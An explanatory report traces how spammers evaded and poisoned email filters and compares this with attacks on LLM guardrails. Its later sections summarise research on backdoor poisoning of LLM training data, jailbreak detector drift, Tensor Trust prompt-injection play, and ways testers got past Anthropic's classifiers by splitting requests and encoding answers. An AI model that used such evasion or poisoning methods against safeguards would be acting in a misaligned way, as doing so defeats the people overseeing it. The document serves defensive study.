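A spammer can sometimes get a message past a filter with one small change. Suppose a message scores 5.5, with 4.5 points for its drug names and links and one point for an invalid date. If the spammer corrects the date, the score falls to 4.5, below the filter's threshold, and the message gets through with the same drug names and links. A filter can therefore stop working even when spam as a whole changes slowly.

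### From images to PDF files

In 2004, spammers began putting their text into pictures, where filters that analysed words couldn't read it. This was a change of channel as well as of method, because the advertisement now arrived through a part of the message that most filters didn't examine. The contest that followed took several rounds:

| What filter makers did | How spammers responded |
|---|---|
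| Analysed the words in the message | Put the words in a picture on a website and linked to it |
| Blocked most pictures stored on the web | Put the picture inside the message |
| Compared pictures with known spam pictures | Varied each copy, or cut the picture into pieces that the email program put back together |
| Used text recognition, which turns a picture of words back into text | Added visual noise, odd fonts and tilted letters |

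By the spring of 2007, filters were catching much of this spam. They could classify a picture by features such as its colours and the area that text covered, without reading the text. The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files* quotes an engineer at MessageLabs, an email security company, as saying that some large businesses had begun blocking all mail with image attachments.

Spammers then tried several methods at once. The security company Kaspersky describes animated pictures from February 2007 that split an advertisement across several frames and turned the pieces at different angles. The technique failed because the pictures were too hard to read. In March, spammers began linking to pictures on free hosting sites, a method close to the one they had started with years earlier. Many email programs loaded these pictures automatically, but Kaspersky says this failed too.

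PDF files worked better at first. *PDF Spam* (Johnston, 2007), a report for MessageLabs, explains that nearly every office computer could open a PDF and that many simple filters let through any message with one attached. Better filters also had trouble. *Image Spammers Utilize PDF* (Prince, 2007) reports that a typical filter sent text files to one scanner and images to another, but a PDF could contain both.

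MessageLabs saw its first large PDF spam mailing in mid-June 2007. Every message carried the same file, so a filter could stop it with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. By 3 July, *New mutation of PDF spam* (Van Horenbeeck, 2007) was describing files with varying page sizes and text obscured to defeat text recognition. Spammers had taken less than three weeks to reuse methods from image spam. Johnston explains that they already had software for randomising images and only had to make it put the results into PDFs.

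Spammers who changed channels didn't have to start again, because their old disguises worked in the new channel too. The filter makers also had some of the tools they needed, such as fingerprints, but they first had to get their scanners to open the PDFs. Some were damaged in ways that defeated strict scanning software, although Adobe's reader repaired and displayed them. Johnston couldn't tell whether spammers had damaged them on purpose.

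Stock fraudsters were usually the first to switch methods. They bought cheap shares, promoted them by email and sold when the price rose. Kaspersky found that they were the first spammers to use noisy images, then PDFs and, in October 2007, MP3 sound files. Spammers advertising medicines and online casinos took up PDFs later.

Attackers have since used QR codes, square barcodes that a phone can read, in much the same way. The code hides a web address in a picture, and the victim opens the address on a phone that the company's filters may not cover.

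### Why the counts disagreed

Security companies agreed that image spam fell during 2007 but disagreed about how much of it there had been. Symantec's figures come from its report *The State of Spam* (2007) and ITWeb's *Spam on the rise* (2007), and Kaspersky's come from its own *Spam Evolution*. Prince reports figures from Commtouch, another security company, as does Silicon Republic's *Spam hits all-time high during Q3 2007*.

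| Company | Image spam in early 2007 | In the second quarter | In the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 52% (January) | 14.5% (June) | About 10% (August) |
| Kaspersky | 33% (January) | 18.8% (June) | No figure |
| Commtouch | 30% (first quarter) | Under 15% | Under 5% |

Wang and colleagues found that image attachments appeared in no more than 5% of the Spam Archive's messages in any year. The archive, which the SpamAssassin study used, therefore holds little trace of the move to image spam, one of the largest shifts in the history of spam. Anyone who ranked threats by that archive alone would have put image spam near the bottom.

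Estimates of PDF spam varied even more. Some of those below come from Computerworld's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam*, Dark Reading's *PDF Spam Declines Sharply* (2007), the security site SPAMfighter and Kaspersky's *Spam evolution* for the second quarter:

| Company | Date in 2007 | PDF share of spam | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Late June | 2–6% | Kaspersky |
| Secure Computing | Early July | About 4% | Computerworld |
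| Commtouch | Early July | 10–15% | SPAMfighter |
| McAfee | July | 2.6% | The Register |
| Symantec | July | 2–7% | The Register |
| MessageLabs | July | About 30% | The Register |
| MessageLabs | August | About 20% | Johnston |
| Symantec | Early August | Nearly 20% | ITWeb |
| Sophos | Early August | Close to 30% | Dark Reading |
| Symantec | End of August | Under 1% | ITWeb |
| Sophos | End of August | Almost zero | Dark Reading |

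The companies' figures differ partly because of timing. Spammers sent image spam in waves, according to the technology site iTnews, so a company could get very different figures a few days apart. PDF spam was just as uneven. Computerworld reports that one PDF newsletter went out more than five billion times in its first few days. On 7 August, a single stock campaign raised total junk mail volume by 30%, according to Government Technology. The companies also had different customers, and Kaspersky's reports mostly describe mail in Russia.

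The companies didn't all count the same mail either. Symantec's spam rate, for example, leaves out messages that Symantec blocked at the network level. Suppose 100 of 1,000 spam messages carry PDFs. A company that counts every message reports 10%. Another company rejects 700 messages from known spam senders, only 20 of which have PDFs. It counts 80 messages with PDFs among the remaining 300 and reports 27%.

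The same problem makes it hard to tell when an attack has stopped. In Microsoft's *Where has all the pdf spam gone?* (2007), an analyst reports that matches for his PDF spam rules fell from about two million a day to a few tens of thousands after 20 August. He thought spammers had probably paused, but he also considered whether other rules were catching the messages first, whether blacklists were stopping them before the filter scanned their contents, and whether the statistics were wrong. The total amount of mail was as high as ever. Symantec and Sophos recorded the same collapse, so most of it was probably real, but one company's count of blocked attacks couldn't have shown that.

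### Why PDF spam ended

Kaspersky credits filters with ending PDF spam, which it says reached nearly 10% of all spam before filters learned to detect it and was over by the end of July. That date is too early for the companies that recorded their highest figures in August, though it may be right for Russia. Kaspersky also says that filters generally take weeks or months to catch up with a new trick, which fits the two months or so that PDF spam lasted.

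Sophos consultant Graham Cluley gave Government Technology a different explanation. He said that PDFs took a while to open and that people soon learned not to bother with ones from strangers. Image spam had shown its advertisement as soon as the message appeared. If Cluley is right, PDF spam would have failed even without filters that could read it.

The stock fraudsters behind much of the image spam faced problems besides filters. Prince reports that Commtouch attributed the decline partly to better filters and partly to tougher enforcement against stock scams. Kaspersky adds that even gullible people had stopped responding to stock tips. These changes all happened within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much of the decline the filters caused.

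Each new disguise also had to leave the advertisement clear enough for a person to understand. The animated pictures weren't clear enough, and Kaspersky found the sound files almost impossible to listen to. In September 2007, some spammers went back to a trick from 2003 and replaced letters with symbols, but Kaspersky's *Spam evolution* for that quarter describes the results as unreadable. This limit may be weaker for attacks on LLMs, because a model may follow a request in a language or code that most people couldn't read.

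Image spam nearly disappeared in 2008, then returned briefly at the end of 2011, when it reached 8% of all spam. Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012) describes the 2006 outbreak as the first major campaign its author had seen that evaded filters well, and reports that most filters had since adapted.

### Faster mailings and more of them

Supporters of prioritizing defenses against common attacks rely on quick updates to limit what attackers gain by moving. Spammers partly got around these updates by finishing before they arrived. Most shared blacklists of spam senders changed once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within that hour, then switched to another. Kaspersky reports that a normal mailing took about two days in 2007, but from August some spammers sent theirs in 15 to 30 minutes. By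 late September, these fast mailings made up as much as 10% of spam on some days.

To send a mailing quickly, spammers had to keep messages small, so they usually left out the random text and elaborate pictures that helped confuse filters. Filter makers also got faster, and Kaspersky began using a service that could respond to a new mailing immediately. Weekly updates could work against a trick that lasted all summer, but they would have come too late to stop a mailing that finished in half an hour.

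Spammers also sent more messages. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) reports that spam volume in October 2007 was 263% higher than in September 2006. Better filters may have contributed, because a spammer whose delivery rate falls from 10% to 1% has to send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. Kaspersky found that spam had doubled over the year and gave other reasons, including more email users and more hijacked computers to send from.

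The volume of spam is a poor measure of the harm it did. By 2007, as much as 80% of email was spam, up from about 10% in 1998, but only a small fraction reached inboxes. The Hotmail researchers thought the problem was stabilising for users, most of whom now found spam an annoyance rather than a threat to their use of email. They warned that spam would overwhelm inboxes without constant work and new filtering methods.

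## How spammers attacked filters that learn from mail

When developers write a filter's rules by hand, as SpamAssassin's did, a new kind of spam can get past the filter until the next release. A filter that learns from the mail it receives can adapt much sooner because nobody has to write a rule. But spammers write much of that mail, so they can influence what the filter learns and may be able to change the filter when they can't get a message past it.

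### How a Bayesian filter works

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002), a programmer, describes spending about six months on rules that each looked for one feature of spam. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch without more false alarms. He then tried counting words.

His program counted how often every word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs *b* times in *N<sub>b</sub>* spam messages and *g* times in *N<sub>g</sub>* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

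*p* = (*b*/*N<sub>b</sub>*) / (*b*/*N<sub>b</sub>* + 2*g*/*N<sub>g</sub>*)

Graham doubled *g* to reduce false alarms, because most users would much rather receive spam than lose a legitimate message. He kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave new words a probability of 0.4.

When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

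*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>…*p*<sub>15</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>…*p*<sub>15</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>15</sub>))

The filter treats the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than five spams in 1,000 and raised no false alarms.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. A word with probability *p* multiplies the odds that a message is spam by *p*/(1 − *p*), so a word at 0.99 multiplies them by 99 and a word at 0.01 divides them by 99. Suppose a short advertisement has only two telling words, "guarantee" and "prices", and the spammer adds two innocuous ones. With the probabilities from Graham's mail, the result is:

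| Telling words in the message | Odds of spam | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| "guarantee" (0.976) and "prices" (0.936) | About 600 to 1 | 0.998 |
| The same, plus "quite" (0.031) | About 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus "quite" and "various" (0.061) | About 1.2 to 1 | 0.55 |

The advertisement still has its sales pitch, but its score is now well below the threshold. Most spam was harder to disguise. One message in Graham's appendix had more than fifteen words with a spam probability of 0.99, so "quite" and "various" wouldn't have been among the fifteen words that the filter counted.

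Graham thought spammers would struggle to find words that would get past the filters, because each user's filter learned from that user's mail. His own filter once let through a spam that happened to mention the programming languages Perl and Python and the name of a friend. Most people's filters would have treated those words as neutral.

He also expected the filter to learn new disguises by itself. A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" a probability of 0.9998. The misspelling scored higher because only spammers used it, while people who wrote to him about spam used the correct spelling. A hand-written filter would have needed a new rule for the misspelling.

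### Evasion and poisoning

People have used the phrase "Bayesian poisoning" for two different attacks. In evasion, the spammer changes a message so that the existing filter lets it through, for example by adding "quite" and "various" to an advertisement. In poisoning, the spammer sends messages that change the filter when it trains on them, so that it misclassifies later mail.

An advertisement padded with ordinary words such as "quite" and "various" can both evade a filter and poison it. If it reaches an inbox and the recipient marks it as spam, retraining can help the filter catch similar advertisements, but the filter also learns to associate those words with spam and becomes slightly more likely to block legitimate messages that contain them.

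### Guessing innocuous words

Spammers who knew nothing about a user's filter had to guess which words would get a message through. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes tests he had presented in 2004 on POPFile, a Bayesian filter. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Graham had seen real spam with random words added, as well as passages copied from books and news articles. These additions rarely worked on his filter, because they didn't look much like his legitimate mail.

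Better guesses worked on some filters. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took one short spam and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words. They tested these on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, each of which had learned from a collection of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. SpamBayes labels a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. It labelled this many of each 1,000 versions as legitimate:

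| Words added | Random dictionary words | Common English words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 |

With 50 common words, SpamBayes labelled 984 of the 1,000 messages as unsure, which may be enough for a spammer if the user's email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little. It still labelled 735 of the versions with 100 common words as legitimate.

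CRM114 caught every version. It looks at sequences of words as well as single words, and Wittel and Wu suggest that some of the added words formed sequences typical of spam. A spammer who had tested the attack only on SpamBayes would have wrongly expected it to work on CRM114. The results may make SpamBayes look weaker than it is, since Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test messages' minimal headers. Headers record a message's sender and route, and most Bayesian filters rely on them heavily.

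Spammers could also look for words that suited a particular recipient. In the mailing list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that his filter strongly associated about 40% of the uncommon words near his email address online with legitimate mail. Spammers already collected addresses from web pages, so they could have collected these words at the same time. This weakens Graham's argument that personal filters would keep the useful words secret.

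### What feedback was worth

Graham-Cumming got much better results when he could tell which messages had arrived. Each one contained a web bug, a small image that an email program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. The sender can see from the request that somebody has opened the message. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages with different random words to one user and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. This gave him a short list of words that could get a spam through.

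If the email program doesn't load remote images, the server gets no request and the spammer can't tell a blocked message from a delivered one. This defence takes away the information a spammer needs to find the filter's mistakes, but it doesn't make the filter more accurate.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how useful that information was. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set both to wrongly flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflected users' labelling mistakes. They then used the weight each filter gave to each word to estimate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

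Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. Common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best method without feedback was to choose words that were much more frequent in ordinary writing than in spam:

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy | Test messages |
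|---|---|---|---|
| Compares ordinary writing with spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| Tests words and uses the first that help | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Tests words and uses the best | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

The 112-word result came from news articles and the 149-word result from online discussion groups. The news vocabulary worked best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which source to use.

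Lowd and Meek's method starts with a message so close to the filter's threshold that adding one word can change whether it gets blocked, so each test shows whether the added word helps. Adding one word to a blatant spam would teach a spammer little, since the filter would probably block it either way.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes before any attack but was easier to fool, so a developer who compared the two only on stored mail would have chosen the more vulnerable one. Nine well-chosen words were enough to fool it. It gave some words very large weights, which made it more accurate on ordinary mail but easier to fool once a spammer found those words. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

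Testing a filter is worthwhile only if many people share it. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million spams delivered, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. In the earlier formula, the tests are part of *K*, the one-time cost of switching, and a shared filter raises *n*, the number of attempts that can make up for it.

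A shared filter is also harder to keep secret. Even if remote images are blocked, a spammer can send test messages to their own account, as spammers did at Hotmail. Lowd and Meek say that random mistakes by the filter wouldn't stop this, because the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's experience, Bursztein (2018) recommends limiting how many messages each account or internet address can test. But he adds that such limits helped create a market in stolen accounts and addresses.

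### How well retraining worked

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. To test this, they added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message, stopping as soon as the message got through. They then trained the filters on 5,000 newer messages, including the disguised spam, and gave these extra weight by duplicating them.

| Filter | Words used | Fall in blocked spam before retraining | After retraining |
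|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First found | 62.5% | None |
| Naive Bayes | Best found | 87.2% | None |
| Maximum entropy | First found | 99.8% | None |
| Maximum entropy | Best found | 99.9% | 0.15% |

Once the filters were retrained on spam containing the words, those words stopped helping spam get through. This supports the idea that defenders can begin with common attacks and update quickly when attackers change their methods. But the experiment didn't include a spammer who tested the retrained filters and found new words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" developers can retrain faster than spammers can search.

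### Attacks on the training

Graham-Cumming tested one way to exploit retraining. He sent large numbers of spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to a filter that trained on every message using its own verdicts as labels. The filter classified the messages as spam based on their headers and added them to its records.

These messages made genuine spam words look rarer. Suppose "refinance" occurs in 400 of 4,000 spam messages and 20 of 4,000 legitimate ones. Graham's formula gives it a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. If a spammer adds 36,000 junk messages, "refinance" occurs in only 1% of spam, and its probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5, so the word no longer counts against a message.

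The attack worked, but it was very inefficient. It took 341,700 junk messages to lower the share of spam that Graham-Cumming's filter caught from 99.8% to just under 97%, and it let through 101 of the 3,417 real spams. A developer could stop the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records or by not training the filter on its own verdicts. A jailbreak detector that trains on its own verdicts might be vulnerable to a similar attack.

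*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a much easier attack, which makes the filter block legitimate mail so that users have to search their spam folders or turn the filter off. The paper assumes that an organisation periodically retrains SpamBayes on everyone's mail and correctly labels every attack message as spam, so the attacker doesn't have to fool anyone into thinking the messages are legitimate.

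In the broad version, each attack message contains a whole dictionary. Suppose "scaffolding" occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. After 101 attack messages, the word occurs in 0.4% of legitimate mail and about 2% of spam. SpamBayes's basic score for the word rises from 0 to 2/(2 + 0.4), or about 0.83, so it counts as evidence of spam. The same 101 messages also raise the scores of thousands of other uncommon words.

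Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of email that included messages from the energy company Enron. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when attack messages made up 1% of the training mail and each contained 90,000 words from online discussion groups. Words from the groups worked better than a standard dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings.

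When attack messages made up only 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. A developer who monitored message length would probably notice them.

The targeted version is harder to detect. A company that wants to hide a rival's bid from a customer could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 particular messages. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in a message, the attack changed SpamBayes's classification of it 60% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, the classification changed 32% of the time.

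One of the two defences they tested trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it lowers their accuracy too much. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, in a test set of 50, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence therefore caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam, though the test included only 120 ordinary spam messages. It needs extra training runs for every message, and it failed against the targeted attack, which affects a message that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't in the test set.

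The other defence moves the thresholds for "spam" and "legitimate" to fit the scores after an attack. It stopped SpamBayes from labelling any legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail, SpamBayes labelled almost all real spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

Retraining repaired Lowd and Meek's filters but ruined SpamBayes, probably because the dictionary attack affected more words. Lowd and Meek's spammer used a list of 1,000 words, and their filters could stop treating those as signs of legitimate mail while still relying on many others. The dictionary attack changed the scores of most of the words that SpamBayes relied on.

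### Poisoning outside experiments

Spammers don't seem to have used the dictionary attack much. Stern, Mason and Shepherd described a version in 2004. According to Graham-Cumming, they found that adding common words to spam reduced the share of flagged messages that really were spam from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. When Nelson and colleagues published their results, Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since he, Stern and Shepherd described theirs. He suggested limiting how many words a filter learns from any one message.

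The lack of attacks fits spammers' motives, since a filter that blocks legitimate mail helps them only if users stop using it. A rival bidder would have more reason to try the targeted version, but few people would notice one missing email, so the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened.

Spammers poisoned filters by lying about which messages were spam. Large email providers let users mark a message as "not spam" and train their filters on the answers. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of these votes at one large provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let them keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts that may have taken part.

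Google saw the same attack on Gmail. Bursztein describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups, but doesn't say how much spam got through as a result. False reports suit spammers better than dictionary attacks because they make the filter let spam in.

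Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or addresses. He also advises running a new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known examples. A limit per account is less useful against an attacker who controls a million accounts. The fixed set has the same weakness as Nelson and colleagues' test of each message, since it can't reveal damage to kinds of mail it doesn't include.

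### When attackers can change the counts

A Bayesian filter is a form of frequency-based prioritisation because it uses counts from past mail to decide what to block. As discussed earlier, attackers respond to defences built on such counts. They can also change the counts themselves by poisoning the mail the filter learns from.

The same could happen to a team that ranks channels by hand. If a company records 900 typed attacks and 100 email attacks a month, email makes up 10% of the total. An attacker who plans to use email could send 9,000 copied jailbreaks through the text box and reduce email's share to 1%. A ranking by expected harm would be harder to manipulate, because copied jailbreaks that never succeed add nothing to it. Counting accounts instead of attempts would also help, unless the attacker has thousands of accounts.

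Poisoning also makes fast updates riskier. Retraining every hour gives spammers little time to use a new list of words, but it also leaves the developer little time to check the training data. If the developer spends a week checking each update, the filter remains open to evasion during that week. Cisco accepts some of this delay when it updates its LLM guardrails.

LLMs learn from far more text than any spam filter, and much of it comes from public web pages that anyone can edit or create. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though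 the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests containing the trigger phrase, and success again depended mainly on the number of examples rather than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result, but the finding suggests that adding more clean data isn't a reliable defence.

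Systems that learn from their users are closer to the retrained spam filter. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a chatbot that trained on its conversations. Researchers sent it toxic messages, and it became toxic after the next update.

Developers can screen training data with a safety classifier, but it may miss examples that attackers have disguised. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) tested this with Llama Guard, a widely used classifier. Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful training examples, but only 7 of 100 that the researchers had altered to make the harm less obvious.

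## How attacks on LLMs change after a new guardrail on text

Like a spam filter, a jailbreak detector that learns from users' conversations has to keep up with changes in what people write. Someone whose jailbreak stops working could reword it and try again in the same text box, as spammers did with their sales pitches. AI companies publish little of their traffic, so most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from old collections of prompts, an online game, recruited testers and automated attacks.

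### How quickly a detector went out of date

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That is a large increase for a company that needs to catch nearly all jailbreaks, but the old detector still caught more than 90% of them. Spam sometimes changed much more abruptly. For example, SpamAssassin's rules missed nearly all of one kind of spam that was becoming common.

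The researchers then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far, using its own verdicts as labels. Over the whole period, this cut misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which was as good as retraining with correct labels. The method works if the detector already recognises most early uses of a new jailbreak, because it can then learn the new wording from them. If it misses those early uses, it learns to classify them as harmless. When the detector started with only one week of correctly labelled prompts, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with retraining on its own verdicts and 98.0% without retraining, at a false positive rate of 1%.

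The retrained detector did badly on attacks unlike any it had seen. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreaks, counting only prompts that produced a harmful answer. It caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

A second method caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer and replaces the harmful request with ten others. If the rest of the prompt also gets harmful answers to several different kinds of request, it is probably a jailbreak. This method doesn't depend on wording, but it can only find attacks that have already worked.

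The slow change in the collection may partly reflect how the researchers built it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that used 76 examples from a website where people voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. Each wording therefore appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. Real traffic may contain more wordings that appear only once. The collection also leaves out jailbreaks that work for only one request or need several messages.

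Nobody whose jailbreak is in the collection was trying to get past this detector, which didn't exist in 2023, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about it. Some people probably changed their jailbreaks because AI companies had trained models to refuse the old ones. Others may have switched because a new jailbreak was popular, and we can't tell the two reasons apart from votes on a website. Anyone who kept a working jailbreak private wouldn't appear there. Nobody tried to poison the detector either, even though it was trained on its own outputs.

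*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations and did not become more complex over time, while assistants became safer. This is evidence against an arms race in which attackers need more skill each round. People could still be changing their methods, since a new wording can be as simple as the old one.

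### Fifteen updates to a commercial guardrail

More recent evidence comes from a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to other businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Sangfor, report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the guardrail needed updates for 15 new threats between April and June 2026. An automated system produced 14 of the updates. Staff took over the other after two failed attempts, because the system couldn't generate good training examples in the language of the attack.

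For each update, staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples. LLMs then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, the system checks them, and the guardrail trains on those that pass. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the attack.

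Each version of the guardrail is trained on examples of the newest threat and all earlier ones. The sixth update did almost as well on the first threat as the version built to stop it. Old attacks are therefore less likely to start working again, which may have happened with old spam and SpamAssassin.

Ming and colleagues describe six of the 15 threats in detail. Three were ways of disguising a request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese. The other three were subjects the guardrail had not learned to block, such as help with gambling. People who asked about gambling in plain language hadn't changed their method to get past the guardrail, so the number of new threats overstates how often attackers adapted.

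Role-play, one of the disguises, mainly caused false alarms. Before its update, the guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful requests written as role-play but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. Afterwards it caught 97.7% and flagged 1.7%. For gambling, the update raised the share of harmful requests caught from 42.6% to 98.9%.

These figures show that a guardrail in use can need retraining every few days, but not whether earlier updates caused the later threats. Sangfor's staff also look for new jailbreaks in research papers, security forums and their own tests, so a technique may reach their list before many attackers use it. A before-and-after comparison would need the share of traffic that used each method, which the company hasn't published.

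### What happened when players changed their defences

The online game Tensor Trust provides that kind of comparison. Each player writes instructions that tell an LLM to guard a virtual bank account, then tries to break into other players' accounts by sending text to the LLMs guarding them. An attack succeeds if the model replies with only "access granted". Players can read every attack on their own account and change their instructions at any time.

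In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024, including players' tests of their own defences. They grouped nearly identical texts into families and looked at what the owner did after a family first broke into an account. Only 27% of the owners returned within a week, but 78% of those who did changed their defence.

| Attacks from the family that broke in | Success before the change | Success after the change |
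|---|---|---|
| Against the player who changed the defence | 52% | 22% |
| Against other players in the same periods | 25% | 26% |

The before and after figures come from partly different break-ins. In the 203 cases with attacks on both the player who changed the defence and other players, before and after the change, the attacks' success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against the others. The likely range is wide, about 13 to 36 points, but the change clearly helped.

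After a player had learned to block a family of attacks, that family still worked in about a quarter of attacks on other accounts, so an attacker could switch targets without writing anything new. This is one reason the result may not apply to a popular chatbot, where a new guardrail blocks the same text for every user and gives attackers more reason to reword it.

In about three-quarters of players' attacks, the attacker was the first to submit the text, and 4.1% of these attacks succeeded. Attacks using a text that the attacker had first received from someone else succeeded 16.4% of the time, and made up only 9% of attacks but 23% of successful ones. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defence but only 0.7% of those that had failed.

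Defenders gain some time because most new kinds of attack fail, though the few that work can spread as other attackers copy them. But Chen and colleagues tracked texts and accounts, not what each blocked attacker did next, so the study can't show what share gave up, reworded an attack or chose another account. The players attacked models from 2023 in a game that rewarded them for it. Someone risking a ban from a service they use every day might stop sooner.

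### How testers got past Anthropic's classifiers

Recruited testers have shown more clearly how attackers can change methods when a guardrail blocks the obvious attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what the model may discuss. For example, the rules let the model help with chemistry homework but not with making dangerous chemicals. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

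The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two broad kinds of attack could still get through. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and has the model put them back together. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals.

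Both attacks exploit the separation between the two classifiers. The parts of a request may look harmless until the model starts assembling them, after the prompt classifier has already run. The innocent names may get past the answer classifier because only the prompt explains what they mean. PDF spam had exploited a similar gap between text and image scanners.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt as the model writes it. The company then paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They later tested two cheaper versions of the new design:

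| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

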